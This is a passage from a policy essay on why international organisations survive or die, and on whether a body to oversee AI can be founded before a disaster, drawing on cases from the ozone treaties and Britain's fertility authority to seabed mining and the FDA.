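The overall result seems to conflict with Elkins and colleagues' finding that constitutions last much longer when they are easy to amend. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Debre and Dijkstra recorded only whether a treaty had an amendment procedure or expiry date, so a procedure that required every member's consent scored the same as one that required a simple majority. Only about a quarter of organisations lacked explicit amendment or withdrawal provisions, which left little variation to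 study. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with flexible organisations having anywhere from about a third to more than three times the risk of rigid ones.

The studies also define an ending differently. Elkins and colleagues count any change made outside the amendment procedure as a replacement, so a very difficult procedure can produce endings almost by definition. The closest equivalent for an organisation is replacement by a successor. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect of flexibility on replacement either, though 16 replacements are too few to be conclusive.

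Another possible reason is that governments can leave an organisation they dislike, while a political party cannot leave its country's constitution. Departures might relieve pressure that would otherwise force members to rewrite or abandon the treaty. If so, organisations whose treaties provide for withdrawal should last longer, but the data show no clear difference.

Staff may also adapt an organisation without changing its treaty. UN officials helped to develop peacekeeping, which the UN Charter did not foresee. After the 2008 financial crisis, IMF staff found new work for the Fund, which many people had thought was no longer useful. Such adaptation would explain why large secretariats seem to matter and amendment clauses do not. It would also fit with the finding that constitutions last longer when judges have more power to interpret them. The main models do not test this explanation directly,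 which would require checking whether amendment clauses matter more for organisations with few staff.

None of this is a good reason to leave an amendment procedure out of an AI treaty, since an AI body will have to revise its technical rules often. The evidence offers little guidance on how easy amendment should be, but it suggests that an amendment clause will achieve little if nobody has the time and expertise to propose revisions.

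### Organisations that exist only on paper

The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of the international economic organisations she studied were functioning. The rest were dead or were what she calls zombies, which continue to exist but make no progress towards their goals. If other fields are similar, survival statistics greatly overstate how many organisations have working authority.

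Experts can disagree about whether an organisation has survived. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of five North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994. Gray writes that it resumed its activities in 2012, after the Arab Spring. But Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, write that it has not met since 2007 and count it as dead, although it still has a working secretariat.

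Strange's argument complicates the finding about staff. She argued that international officials will fight closure because they have too much to lose, including generous pensions. They might succeed even if the organisation no longer does anything useful. But Gray found that trade organisations were more active when they had better staff who could act independently, so capable officials may do more than help their organisations survive.

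An international AI body could easily decline in this way. It might keep holding an annual meeting and publishing a statement long after companies had stopped giving it access to their newest models. Standard datasets would still count it as a survivor. A better measure would be how many important new models it had tested before release, and whether anyone had changed a decision because of the results.

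### How major organisations die

Dijkstra and Debre also measured how often major organisations die. They called an organisation major if at least half of all states belonged to it at some point, if it had strong powers, or if it had 50 or more staff. Of the 534 organisations on the standard list, 153 met at least one of these conditions. Of those 153, 16 (10 per cent) had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor organisations. None of the 11 that met all three conditions had died.

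A check of doubtful cases added five more deaths, including the League of Nations, which the list had treated as replaced by the United Nations. This brings the total to 21 and the share that died to about 14 per cent. Major organisations are still much less likely to die, but most of them qualified as major through their staff numbers, so this partly repeats the finding about staff.

The 21 organisations ceased to exist for very different reasons. After the Second World War, governments replaced several older bodies with a more ambitious system. The collapse of the Soviet Union ended the demand for its military alliance and economic council. A Central American research institute closed because of mismanagement, and an organisation for developing the Kagera river basin never recovered after war in Rwanda forced its staff to leave.

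Of the international organisations that have been dissolved, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which dealt with computing policy, worked in the field closest to AI. It was large enough to count as major, but its field changed quickly and it faced competition from UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation. An AI body will also work in a fast-changing field, and several other organisations may claim the same tasks.

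Organisations usually seem to survive competition, though. Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, found that organisations were more likely to survive if their tasks and subjects overlapped with those of existing ones. This held only when the organisations shared member states, and the link was strongest for those dominated by powerful states. Reinsberg's explanation is that governments keep similar organisations alive so they can take each issue to whichever one suits them. An AI body might survive for this reason and still have little authority, because a government that disliked its findings could turn to another body.

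### When members leave

A government that objects to an organisation's decisions can withdraw, and governments announced more than 400 withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to die, using data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died.

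On average, withdrawals did not clearly raise an organisation's risk of death in the following year, even when several members left at once. The remaining members may agree more easily once a dissatisfied government has gone, and about 40 per cent of departing governments later returned. But organisations rarely die soon after a withdrawal, so the estimate is imprecise and could have missed a moderate effect.

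The departure of a founding member was more serious, and was associated with about five times the risk of the organisation's death (range 1.4 to 20). Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an organisation loses legitimacy when one of its creators gives up on it. They also recognise that the departure may be a symptom of an organisation's troubles rather than their cause. The end of the Cold War, for example, caused both the departure of founding members from the Warsaw Pact and its later dissolution.

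They also report that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The estimated effect is too extreme to take literally, and probably arises because no organisation happened to die in the year after such a departure. The simple counts are more informative. Powerful members left 51 organisations, only five of which later died. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six.

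Two cases suggest that a powerful member's departure is more dangerous when the organisation can't do its job without that member. The UN Industrial Development Organization survived losing a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced the ore used to make aluminium, did not survive Australia's exit. Australia mined about 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, so the remaining members had much less influence over the market.

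An AI body that lost one of the leading AI states could suffer in both ways. Other members might replace the money, but not the access to models that the departing state's companies build. If the body mainly tests those models, its position would be closer to that of the bauxite association. If it mostly trains officials or publishes standards, it could probably carry on.

### What legitimacy crises do

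If organisations need people to believe in their right to decide, a collapse of that belief should weaken them. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné et al., 2022) tested this on 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020. It defines a legitimacy crisis as a period of unusually intense public criticism and protest against an organisation, such as the demonstrations against the World Bank and the IMF in 2000. Such a crisis need not involve a disaster in the field the organisation oversees.

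They compared the timing of these crises with large changes in staff and budgets, looking up to four years ahead. Most of the organisations' budgets or staffs grew after a crisis, but this is not good evidence that crises help, because growth was normal anyway. The World Bank's budget, for example, rose almost steadily for 30 years. In the full statistical analysis, crisis years in general had no clear effect on either cuts or growth.

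Some kinds of crisis did seem to matter. Cuts were more likely when governments and other critics attacked an organisation together, though such broad crises were rare. Crises that combined protests with criticism from elites were associated with both cuts and growth. After the protests around 2000, for example, the World Bank reduced its staff while the IMF expanded. Organisations that could decide by majority vote were more likely to gain resources after a crisis, perhaps because a single hostile member could not block a response. Sommerer and colleagues tested many kinds of crisis at several time lags, so a few of their results may be due to chance.

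Legitimacy may still matter despite these results. Sommerer and colleagues measured public criticism reported by news agencies, and people may criticise an organisation loudly while still accepting its right to decide. An obscure organisation attracts no protests, even if hardly anyone considers it legitimate. Staff and budgets are also imperfect signs of authority, since fewer governments may follow a body's advice even while it remains well funded.

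The results are mildly reassuring for an AI body. Angry headlines after a disputed test would probably not lead to immediate cuts, as long as member governments did not join the criticism. But most of the evidence comes from established organisations such as the United Nations and the European Union. A young body with a small budget and no record of useful work might have more trouble surviving the same criticism.

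### Founding conditions in the data

These datasets do not record whether governments founded an organisation before or after a disaster in its field. The models include wars and economic downturns that happened during an organisation's life. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes that age may partly reflect the circumstances in which an organisation was founded, since one aged 100 dates from before the world wars and one aged 50 from after them. She did not measure those circumstances separately.

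The gap may also affect the finding about staff. Governments founded unusually many organisations just after each world war, including the United Nations in 1945. If war made them willing to pay for large secretariats and to keep supporting the organisations, it could explain part of the link between staff and survival. An AI body founded in calmer conditions might then get less protection from a large staff than the hazard ratios imply.

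Researchers could test this, because they know when each organisation began. They would have to identify the disasters relevant to each field and decide how soon after a disaster an organisation must be founded to count as a response. That is fairly easy for organisations that deal with nuclear accidents or epidemics, but much harder for a union that standardises postal rates.

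## Institutions founded before any disaster

The large datasets don't yet include founding conditions, so the evidence on early founding has to come from individual histories. The founders of these five institutions acted before any disaster, with very different results.

| Institution | Harm before the founding | Main power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties (1985 and 1987) | Ozone loss over Antarctica by 1987, but no measured harm to people | Binding limits on chemicals | In force almost everywhere |
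| Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (Act of 1990) | None, but a birth that caused controversy | Licences for clinics and embryo research | Working |
| US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (1974) | None | Conditions on federal research money | Successor reportedly closed in 2025 |
| International Seabed Authority (1994) | None, because nobody had mined the deep sea commercially | Legal control of minerals beyond national waters | Working, but without rules for mining |
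| US Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | No single accident | Advice to Congress | No budget since 1995 |

Nobody can estimate a survival rate from five cases, especially famous ones. Early bodies that failed quietly have left little trace, and anyone who picks cases already knows how they ended. These five also differ in field, decade and country, so their different outcomes could have many causes. Cases are more useful for showing that something is possible and in what order events happened. For instance, if governments had agreed on a timetable for binding rules before a shock, the shock cannot explain the timetable. The list could also have included other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded before the disaster that strengthened it.

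### How early the founders were

The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but contained no controls on CFCs, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Two months later, British scientists announced a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which did contain controls, in September 1987.

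The Vienna Convention was therefore a pre-crisis agreement, but the Montreal Protocol is harder to classify. IISD writes that the discovery of the ozone hole spurred governments to act, but Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The models predicted no global ozone loss for at least 20 years at existing emission levels, and available measurements of ground-level ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease.

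Benedick had some interest in presenting the treaty he negotiated as foresight, but the order of events supports part of his account. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on his history of the talks, quotes a resolution that the Vienna conference passed alongside the convention. In it, the conference instructed the UN Environment Programme to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. The timetable therefore existed before the hole made news, although the hole may have made the eventual limits stricter.

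The Montreal Protocol followed a scientific shock rather than a galvanising disaster, and there was no great public demand for a treaty. In a US poll taken a few months after the signing, ozone loss ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

British fertility regulation also began with a shock. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in 1978, when IVF was largely unregulated in Britain, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes. She was healthy and nobody had been harmed, but her birth made many people fear what scientists might do with embryos next, and the government appointed a committee of inquiry. A striking demonstration of a new technology can evidently put it on the political agenda even without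 an accident.

The other three fit the definition of a pre-crisis institution more easily. American biologists worried in the early 1970s that moving genes between organisms (recombinant DNA research) might create dangerous microbes, but no such microbe had made anyone ill. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, set up its advisory committee in 1974. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes how individual scientists organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss the risks. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to warn it about new technologies in general. The Seabed Authority fits the definition best, since it regulates an industry that has not yet begun commercial production.

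### Rules that tighten by agreed steps

The ozone treaties are the best-known example of a framework agreement. In this kind of agreement, governments first sign a treaty setting out a shared aim and a way of working, and leave binding limits to later agreements called protocols. A government can join the framework without knowing exactly what it will have to give up.

The Vienna resolution also required a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls before formal talks began. European industry opposed the resolution, and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic", in Benedick's words. It passed with support from the United States, Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and pressure from Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme.

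The first limits were narrow. In an oral history of American diplomats published by ADST, a US negotiator recalls that the initial talks covered eight chemicals, of which five were CFCs and three were halons, used to put out fires on aircraft. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

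They could move this fast because the protocol has two procedures for change. An amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment, which tightens the limits on chemicals already covered, binds every party without further ratification. The parties try to adopt adjustments by consensus but can vote if they don't reach it. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* lists eight rounds of revision between 1990 and 2018.

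By most measures, the Montreal Protocol's results have been excellent. All 197 eligible states and the European Union have joined. The parties have phased out more than 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), and scientists expect the ozone layer over much of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The regulated companies came to support the rules because they stood to gain from them. In 1986 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, still said there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. But he was objecting to unilateral rules, which would have hurt American producers and spared their foreign competitors. An international limit applied to all of them and created a market for substitutes that the large chemical companies were well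 placed to make. DuPont endorsed international limits later that year. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation, but the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits it with significant leadership on ozone. Although some officials fought the treaty until late in the talks, a conservative government signed it, so American conservatives had less reason to see it as their opponents' project.

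Founders of an AI body could copy the Vienna resolution's timetable. The resolution set a date for adding powers, but the convention would have stayed in force if governments had missed that date. An AI body set up this way would not depend on a hostile parliament to renew its founding powers. Founders could also let the body tighten an existing testing threshold by an agreed vote, while leaving any new kind of power to the legislature.

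The limits themselves would be harder to copy. Inspectors can count tonnes of a chemical, and a few companies made most of the CFCs. Governments have no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, make a model both useful and dangerous, and they may have no harmless substitute.

The Antarctic Treaty suggests that it matters who joins at the start. Twelve countries with research stations or expeditions in Antarctica signed it in 1959. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions there, gave the parties the right to inspect each other's stations, and set aside rival territorial claims without requiring any country to abandon them. In 1991 the parties added a ban on mining. The treaty is still in force and now has more than 50 parties.

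The Moon Agreement of 1979 committed its parties to set up an international system for sharing the Moon's resources once mining became feasible. This raised the question of who would profit before anyone could. Fewer than 20 countries joined, and the countries most able to reach the Moon, the United States, Russia and China, all stayed out. The founders of the Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, included all the countries then active on the continent, and they postponed their hardest dispute.

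### Cross-party law and visible decisions in Britain

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the committee set up after Louise Brown's birth. Its report of July 1984 recommended a law on fertility treatment and embryo research, and a new body to license both. Parliament took another six years to pass the law. In 1985 a bill that would have banned embryo research won a clear majority in an early Commons vote, but it ran out of time. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional college set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics until the statutory authority took over in 1991.

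The delay gave scientists time to make their case. Unusually, the government's bill contained two versions of the clause on embryo research, one allowing it under licence and the other banning it. The parties mostly let their members vote as they wished, and Parliament chose to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

This was a different kind of agreement from the bargains between party leaders that helped new constitutions. Opponents of embryo research did not get a compromise they liked, but they lost to a coalition drawn from all the main parties, so no party could later treat the law as its rivals' work. Free votes suit matters of conscience better than most AI rules. They might still suit a clause on whether a public body may stop a model's release, since views on that do not divide neatly along party lines.

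The Act gave the authority real power by making it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* gives a maximum prison sentence of ten years for violations. The chair must come from outside medicine and embryo research, which makes it harder to dismiss the authority as doctors and researchers regulating themselves. Clinics and researchers also benefited, because a licence showed patients and prosecutors that their work was legal.

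The authority never won agreement on why embryos need protection. A critique from the Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* argues that the authority's primary purpose is to maintain respect for the embryo. Some witnesses told a House of Lords committee in 2001 that it was hypocritical to profess respect for something one was going to destroy, and Warnock herself came to agree. The system carried on anyway. People could accept a 14-day limit on embryo research for different reasons, or just because it was a clear line that Parliament had settled. Founders of an AI oversight body may likewise need agreement on what the body is allowed to do more than on why AI is dangerous.

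Visible decisions have helped the authority's legitimacy. In 2015 Parliament approved mitochondrial donation, which uses a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases. The authority then decided which clinic could offer it and which patients could have it. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born after the treatment. By then the public could see that the licensing system could allow a new and controversial technique, slowly and under conditions, as well as forbid one.

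Praise from insiders is weaker evidence of acceptance than the record of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) under attack. The former health secretary Frank Dobson called the British system the envy of scientists and clinicians abroad, in a lecture that the HFEA reports on its own website. The authority has also survived proposals to abolish it or merge it with other bodies, and reached its thirtieth anniversary in 2021, according to Cave (2023) in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*. In 2007 a Commons committee criticised its handling of research that mixed human and animal material, and Parliament responded by revising the law. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) still traced the system back to the Warnock report. Buchanan and Keohane argued that critics who propose repairs are treating an institution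 as legitimate.

### How the American DNA committee lost its work

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had no statutory basis. It advised the director of NIH, who issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines are not regulations, but an institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all its research of that kind, including privately funded projects. Several members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the field, but none passed, partly because the guidelines were working, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*. The guidelines' early success therefore helped keep the committee from getting the legal foundation that the British authority later received.

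The feared microbes never appeared. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how NIH relaxed the guidelines, exempted some experiments and handed much of the reviewing to local committees. These were the right responses to a risk that proved smaller than expected, but they left the national committee with less to do. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes its work as in some ways "winding down" by 1982. The committee then found a new task, reviewing proposals to put genes into human patients.

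The committee's most visible decision concerned the first approved experiment of this kind, which would give cancer patients cells carrying a foreign gene. One of the researchers describes it in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*. The committee's vote in 1988 was split, and in October the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, said he wanted unanimity. The researchers supplied more data, and in December the committee approved the experiment by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. At a crowded meeting in January 1989, the activist Jeremy Rifkin announced a lawsuit over the review process. Many disabled people had come to support him. NIH settled the suit, and the first patient received the cells on 22 May.

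The researcher found the public review frustrating, and it slowed the work. It also gave opponents a place to object and made the committee's reasons easier to examine, and the researchers still got their approval. An AI testing body that decided everything privately would avoid such public disputes, but few outsiders would have any basis for trusting its decision to approve a controversial model.

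The committee's influence then declined in stages. From 1995, NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) jointly decided which proposals it needed to review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. A patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 prompted closer scrutiny, and NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* describes a working group that spent four months in 2000 reconsidering the committee's role. But the FDA already had legal authority over such trials, and the committee did not become a regulator after the death. By the time of the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the committee had no formal regulatory role in the trials.

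In 2019 NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials, renamed the committee NExTRAC, and made it a forum on new biotechnologies. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) described the previous decades as a time of "waxing and waning authority".

Sources conflict on whether and when NExTRAC closed. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report from the campaign group Public Citizen, says that the US health department terminated NExTRAC and 74 of its other advisory committees in June 2025 to cut costs. A news story excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society says that members learned of the closure by email in May. They held their last meeting that autumn, and the NIH director praised the report they presented there. Yet NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page shows a charter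 filed on 24 September 2025, valid for two years, and still lists a chair and 13 members.

NIH may have renewed the charter only so that the committee could finish its report. Even with a renewed charter, the committee appears to be largely inactive. Its full cost, including staff, is about $420,000 a year according to its charter, so closing it saved very little. It was also easy to close, because its existence depended on executive officials and no trial needed its approval.

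### Why party balance did not save the Office of Technology Assessment

The board of the Office of Technology Assessment had six senators and six members of the House, half from each of the two main parties. Congress still defunded the Office, which is a warning against relying on opposition seats to protect an AI body. The seats gave both parties a say in which studies the Office did, but neither lost much when the studies stopped.

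The Office's main weakness may have been that nobody needed its permission for anything. If Parliament closed the British fertility authority without replacing it, clinics could not renew their licences, and patients would complain within months. When Congress closed the Office, legislators lost one source of advice but had others, and the public lost reports that few people had read. More than 30 years later, the Office still has no staff or budget.

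An AI body that only publishes evaluations is in a similar position. It would be harder to close if other organizations relied on it, for example if hospitals could buy only models it had tested, or if insurers used its results to set prices. That would also give the tested companies a reason to defend it. But people would then have more to gain or lose from how the body was set up.

### The dispute over seabed mining

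The deep seabed beyond national waters holds nickel, copper, cobalt and other metals. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 declared these minerals the common heritage of humankind and created the International Seabed Authority to control all mining of them. Industrial countries objected to the terms, and most of them joined only after governments negotiated a further agreement in 1994. Governments fought for years over how to divide the profits of an industry that did not yet exist. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over rules they expect to last.

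The Authority's design is inclusive, with a 36-member Council that reserves seats for large consumers of the metals, the countries that have invested most, exporters and developing countries. The Authority has more than 170 members. It is 32 years old and has survived the early decades in which international organisations are most likely to end. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

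The International Seabed Authority still has no rules for mining. It adopted its first exploration rules in 2000, but negotiations over the mining rules will continue into 2027, as the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains. Some governments want to start mining soon, but by July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Elster's second paradox applies here, because for most of these years nobody was about to mine, so nobody had an urgent reason to compromise. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the missing rules.

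The United States never joined the convention. Its own seabed mining law, passed in 1980, was largely dormant until April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it, including for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied for a permit through its American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The company could therefore explore under the Authority's system while seeking permission to mine from the United States.

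Some contractors objected to the Authority's response on procedural grounds. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked all 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach of their obligations. All said they had nothing to report, but two called the request unlawful because a technical commission already had a process for checking compliance. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported in June that the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary had gone to an international tribunal, alleging a "breach of due process". The Tongan-sponsored subsidiary brought a parallel case.

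These are the first cases of their kind to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to give the companies more information about the inquiry, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. It has not decided who is right. But a regulator that improvises its first serious investigation gives the company a chance to challenge the procedure, whether or not the company broke the rules. AI bodies could reduce this risk by publishing their procedures for investigations and appeals before they need them.

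Days after the order, the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary's exploration contract. Several governments insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace had warned that imposing no consequences would look like permission. But refusing the extension before the inquiry had finished would have strengthened the complaint about due process. The episode suggests that the subsidiary still values a contract from the Authority, even while its sister company seeks an American permit.

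In September conservation groups sued the US ocean agency, NOAA, for certifying the company's exploration application without releasing the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). By October the areas claimed under American law rivalled the Authority's own licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). About 80,000 square kilometres of the proposed sites overlap areas the Authority has reserved for its own mining arm and for developing countries. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December.

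The Authority's members largely accept its right to decide. At the July meetings they reaffirmed its exclusive mandate, and Italy has agreed to give up its Council seat to make room for the United States if it joins. But the members could not agree even to ask the tribunal about the legal consequences of mining outside the system. Forty-nine members are at least two years behind on their contributions, and six of those have never paid.

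If the United States issues the permit, the Authority will probably survive, but its authority in practice will depend on whether other governments refuse to let the metal into their markets or start issuing permits of their own. An international AI body would face the same problem if a leading AI state stayed outside it, and probably sooner. A mining company needs ships, years of surveys and a known location on the seabed, whereas an AI company could move a model's release to a more permissive country much faster.

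## What disasters did for institutions

Governments have negotiated over seabed mining for decades without finishing the rules, and no disaster has forced them to move faster. Some specialists expect international talks on AI to drag on in the same way until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out this view. It states that durable regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone" and that governments more often create them after a serious failure.

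### The argument that only a crisis will do

Their argument starts from what each party wants now. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to sign a treaty that restricts them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Smaller powers want access to the technology and a share of the investment, so they are reluctant to impose strict rules. Regulators have too little money and expertise to change any of this. In 2023 the British government promised its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

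A crisis could change these interests, though better summits would not, by making inaction worse for the parties than agreement. It would also leave less time for objections and make a veto harder to defend. This is Elster's second paradox applied to AI. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska is one real case of the paradox. Congress passed a new oil pollution law the following year, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) credits the spill with ending a long deadlock over the legislation.

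Wilkinson and colleagues call preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" and do not hope for one. They also accept that many crises produce no lasting change. The Chatham House case studies suggest four conditions for a lasting result. People must see the event as a shared danger rather than one company's mistake. Someone must be able to decide quickly, with authority that others recognise. Laws, forums or emergency procedures for acting on decisions must already exist. And enough of the parties must have an incentive to keep the new rules after the alarm has passed.

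These conditions are sensible but loose. They come mainly from three cases (the financial crisis of 2007–08, a cyberattack in 2017 and COVID-19), too few to show which conditions matter most. The list also changes within the paper. A later summary of the cases replaces aligned incentives with harm that falls equally on the major powers, and the conclusion adds new technical tools as a fifth condition. The incentives condition is nearly a truism, since governments tend to keep rules that benefit them.

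The condition about existing channels is more informative, and it counts against waiting for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves observe that crises speed up the use of such mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch", and their best examples support this.

### What existed before Chernobyl and the financial crisis

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted two conventions. One obliges countries to give early warning of a nuclear accident that could affect their neighbours, and the other sets out how they will help each other in an emergency.

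After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed within five months on binding rules for reporting nuclear accidents and giving emergency help, partly because they already had a place to negotiate and guidelines to work from. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed since 1957. Its founders wanted it to promote civil nuclear power and to check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, it also brought experts together to write guidelines on both subjects, which it published in 1984 and 1985. These were voluntary, but Chernobyl made governments willing to turn them into law.

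The conventions adopted after Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident in history, gave the IAEA new tasks but very little power to compel anyone. It still could not close a dangerous reactor, or inspect one for safety without an invitation. A broader convention on nuclear safety followed in 1994, but it relies on governments reviewing each other's reports.

The Financial Stability Board has a similar history. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created it in April 2009 to watch for risks to the world's financial system. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which a smaller group of rich countries had set up in 1999, and it had more members and a broader mandate. The G20 also began in 1999, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. The Basel Committee, which wrote the new rules on how much capital banks must hold, dates from 1974.

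But these earlier bodies were also responses to crises. The Forum and the G20 followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, and the Basel Committee followed the failure of Herstatt, a German bank. In finance, each crisis enlarged institutions that an earlier one had prompted. This history supports having an institution in place before the next crisis, but it does not show that governments can found one before the first. The IAEA is better evidence that they can, at least for accidents. Its founders knew what atomic bombs could do, but no reactor accident had yet alarmed the public.

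The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 is the closest of these cases to a likely AI disaster. Within a day, the malicious software locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had begun work only the previous October, but Chatham House reports that its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response. The government later strengthened its national arrangements for cyber emergencies. Very little changed internationally, where no institution had the job of responding.

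The same attack had different results at the two levels. The comparison is imperfect because one government can always reform its own agencies more easily than a hundred can agree on a treaty. But it shows that others will follow a very young body in an emergency if it has expertise they need.

The presence of an older institution behind a successful response is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the late twentieth century most fields of policy had some international body, so almost any disaster would have occurred in a field that already had one. The order of events, as with the IAEA's guidelines, is stronger evidence.

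### How American drug regulation grew

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its main powers over medicines in two steps, each after a public shock. Before the first shock, it enforced a 1906 law that banned mislabelled and contaminated drugs but did not require companies to test them. In 1933 its officials helped draft a stronger law. They also assembled an exhibition of harmful products they had no power to remove from sale, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Congress argued over the bill for five years.

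In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the label said "elixir", a word that implied alcohol, and the product contained none. The following June, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

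The second step followed a disaster that happened mostly outside the United States. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company had not given her adequate evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies in Europe and other places where it was sold. The story reached the American public in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

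That requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. It had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety, but thalidomide gave him the votes for part of a bill he had already written. Even after that near-disaster, Congress left out most of his proposals on prices and patents.

Both times, events made the agency's officials look right. In 1937 they lacked the power to prevent the deaths and had been saying so for years, and in 1962 they had used their power well. Regulators that already had authority over what failed have often fared worse. After the financial crisis, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen several of the lenders that collapsed, and Britain broke up its Financial Services Authority. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

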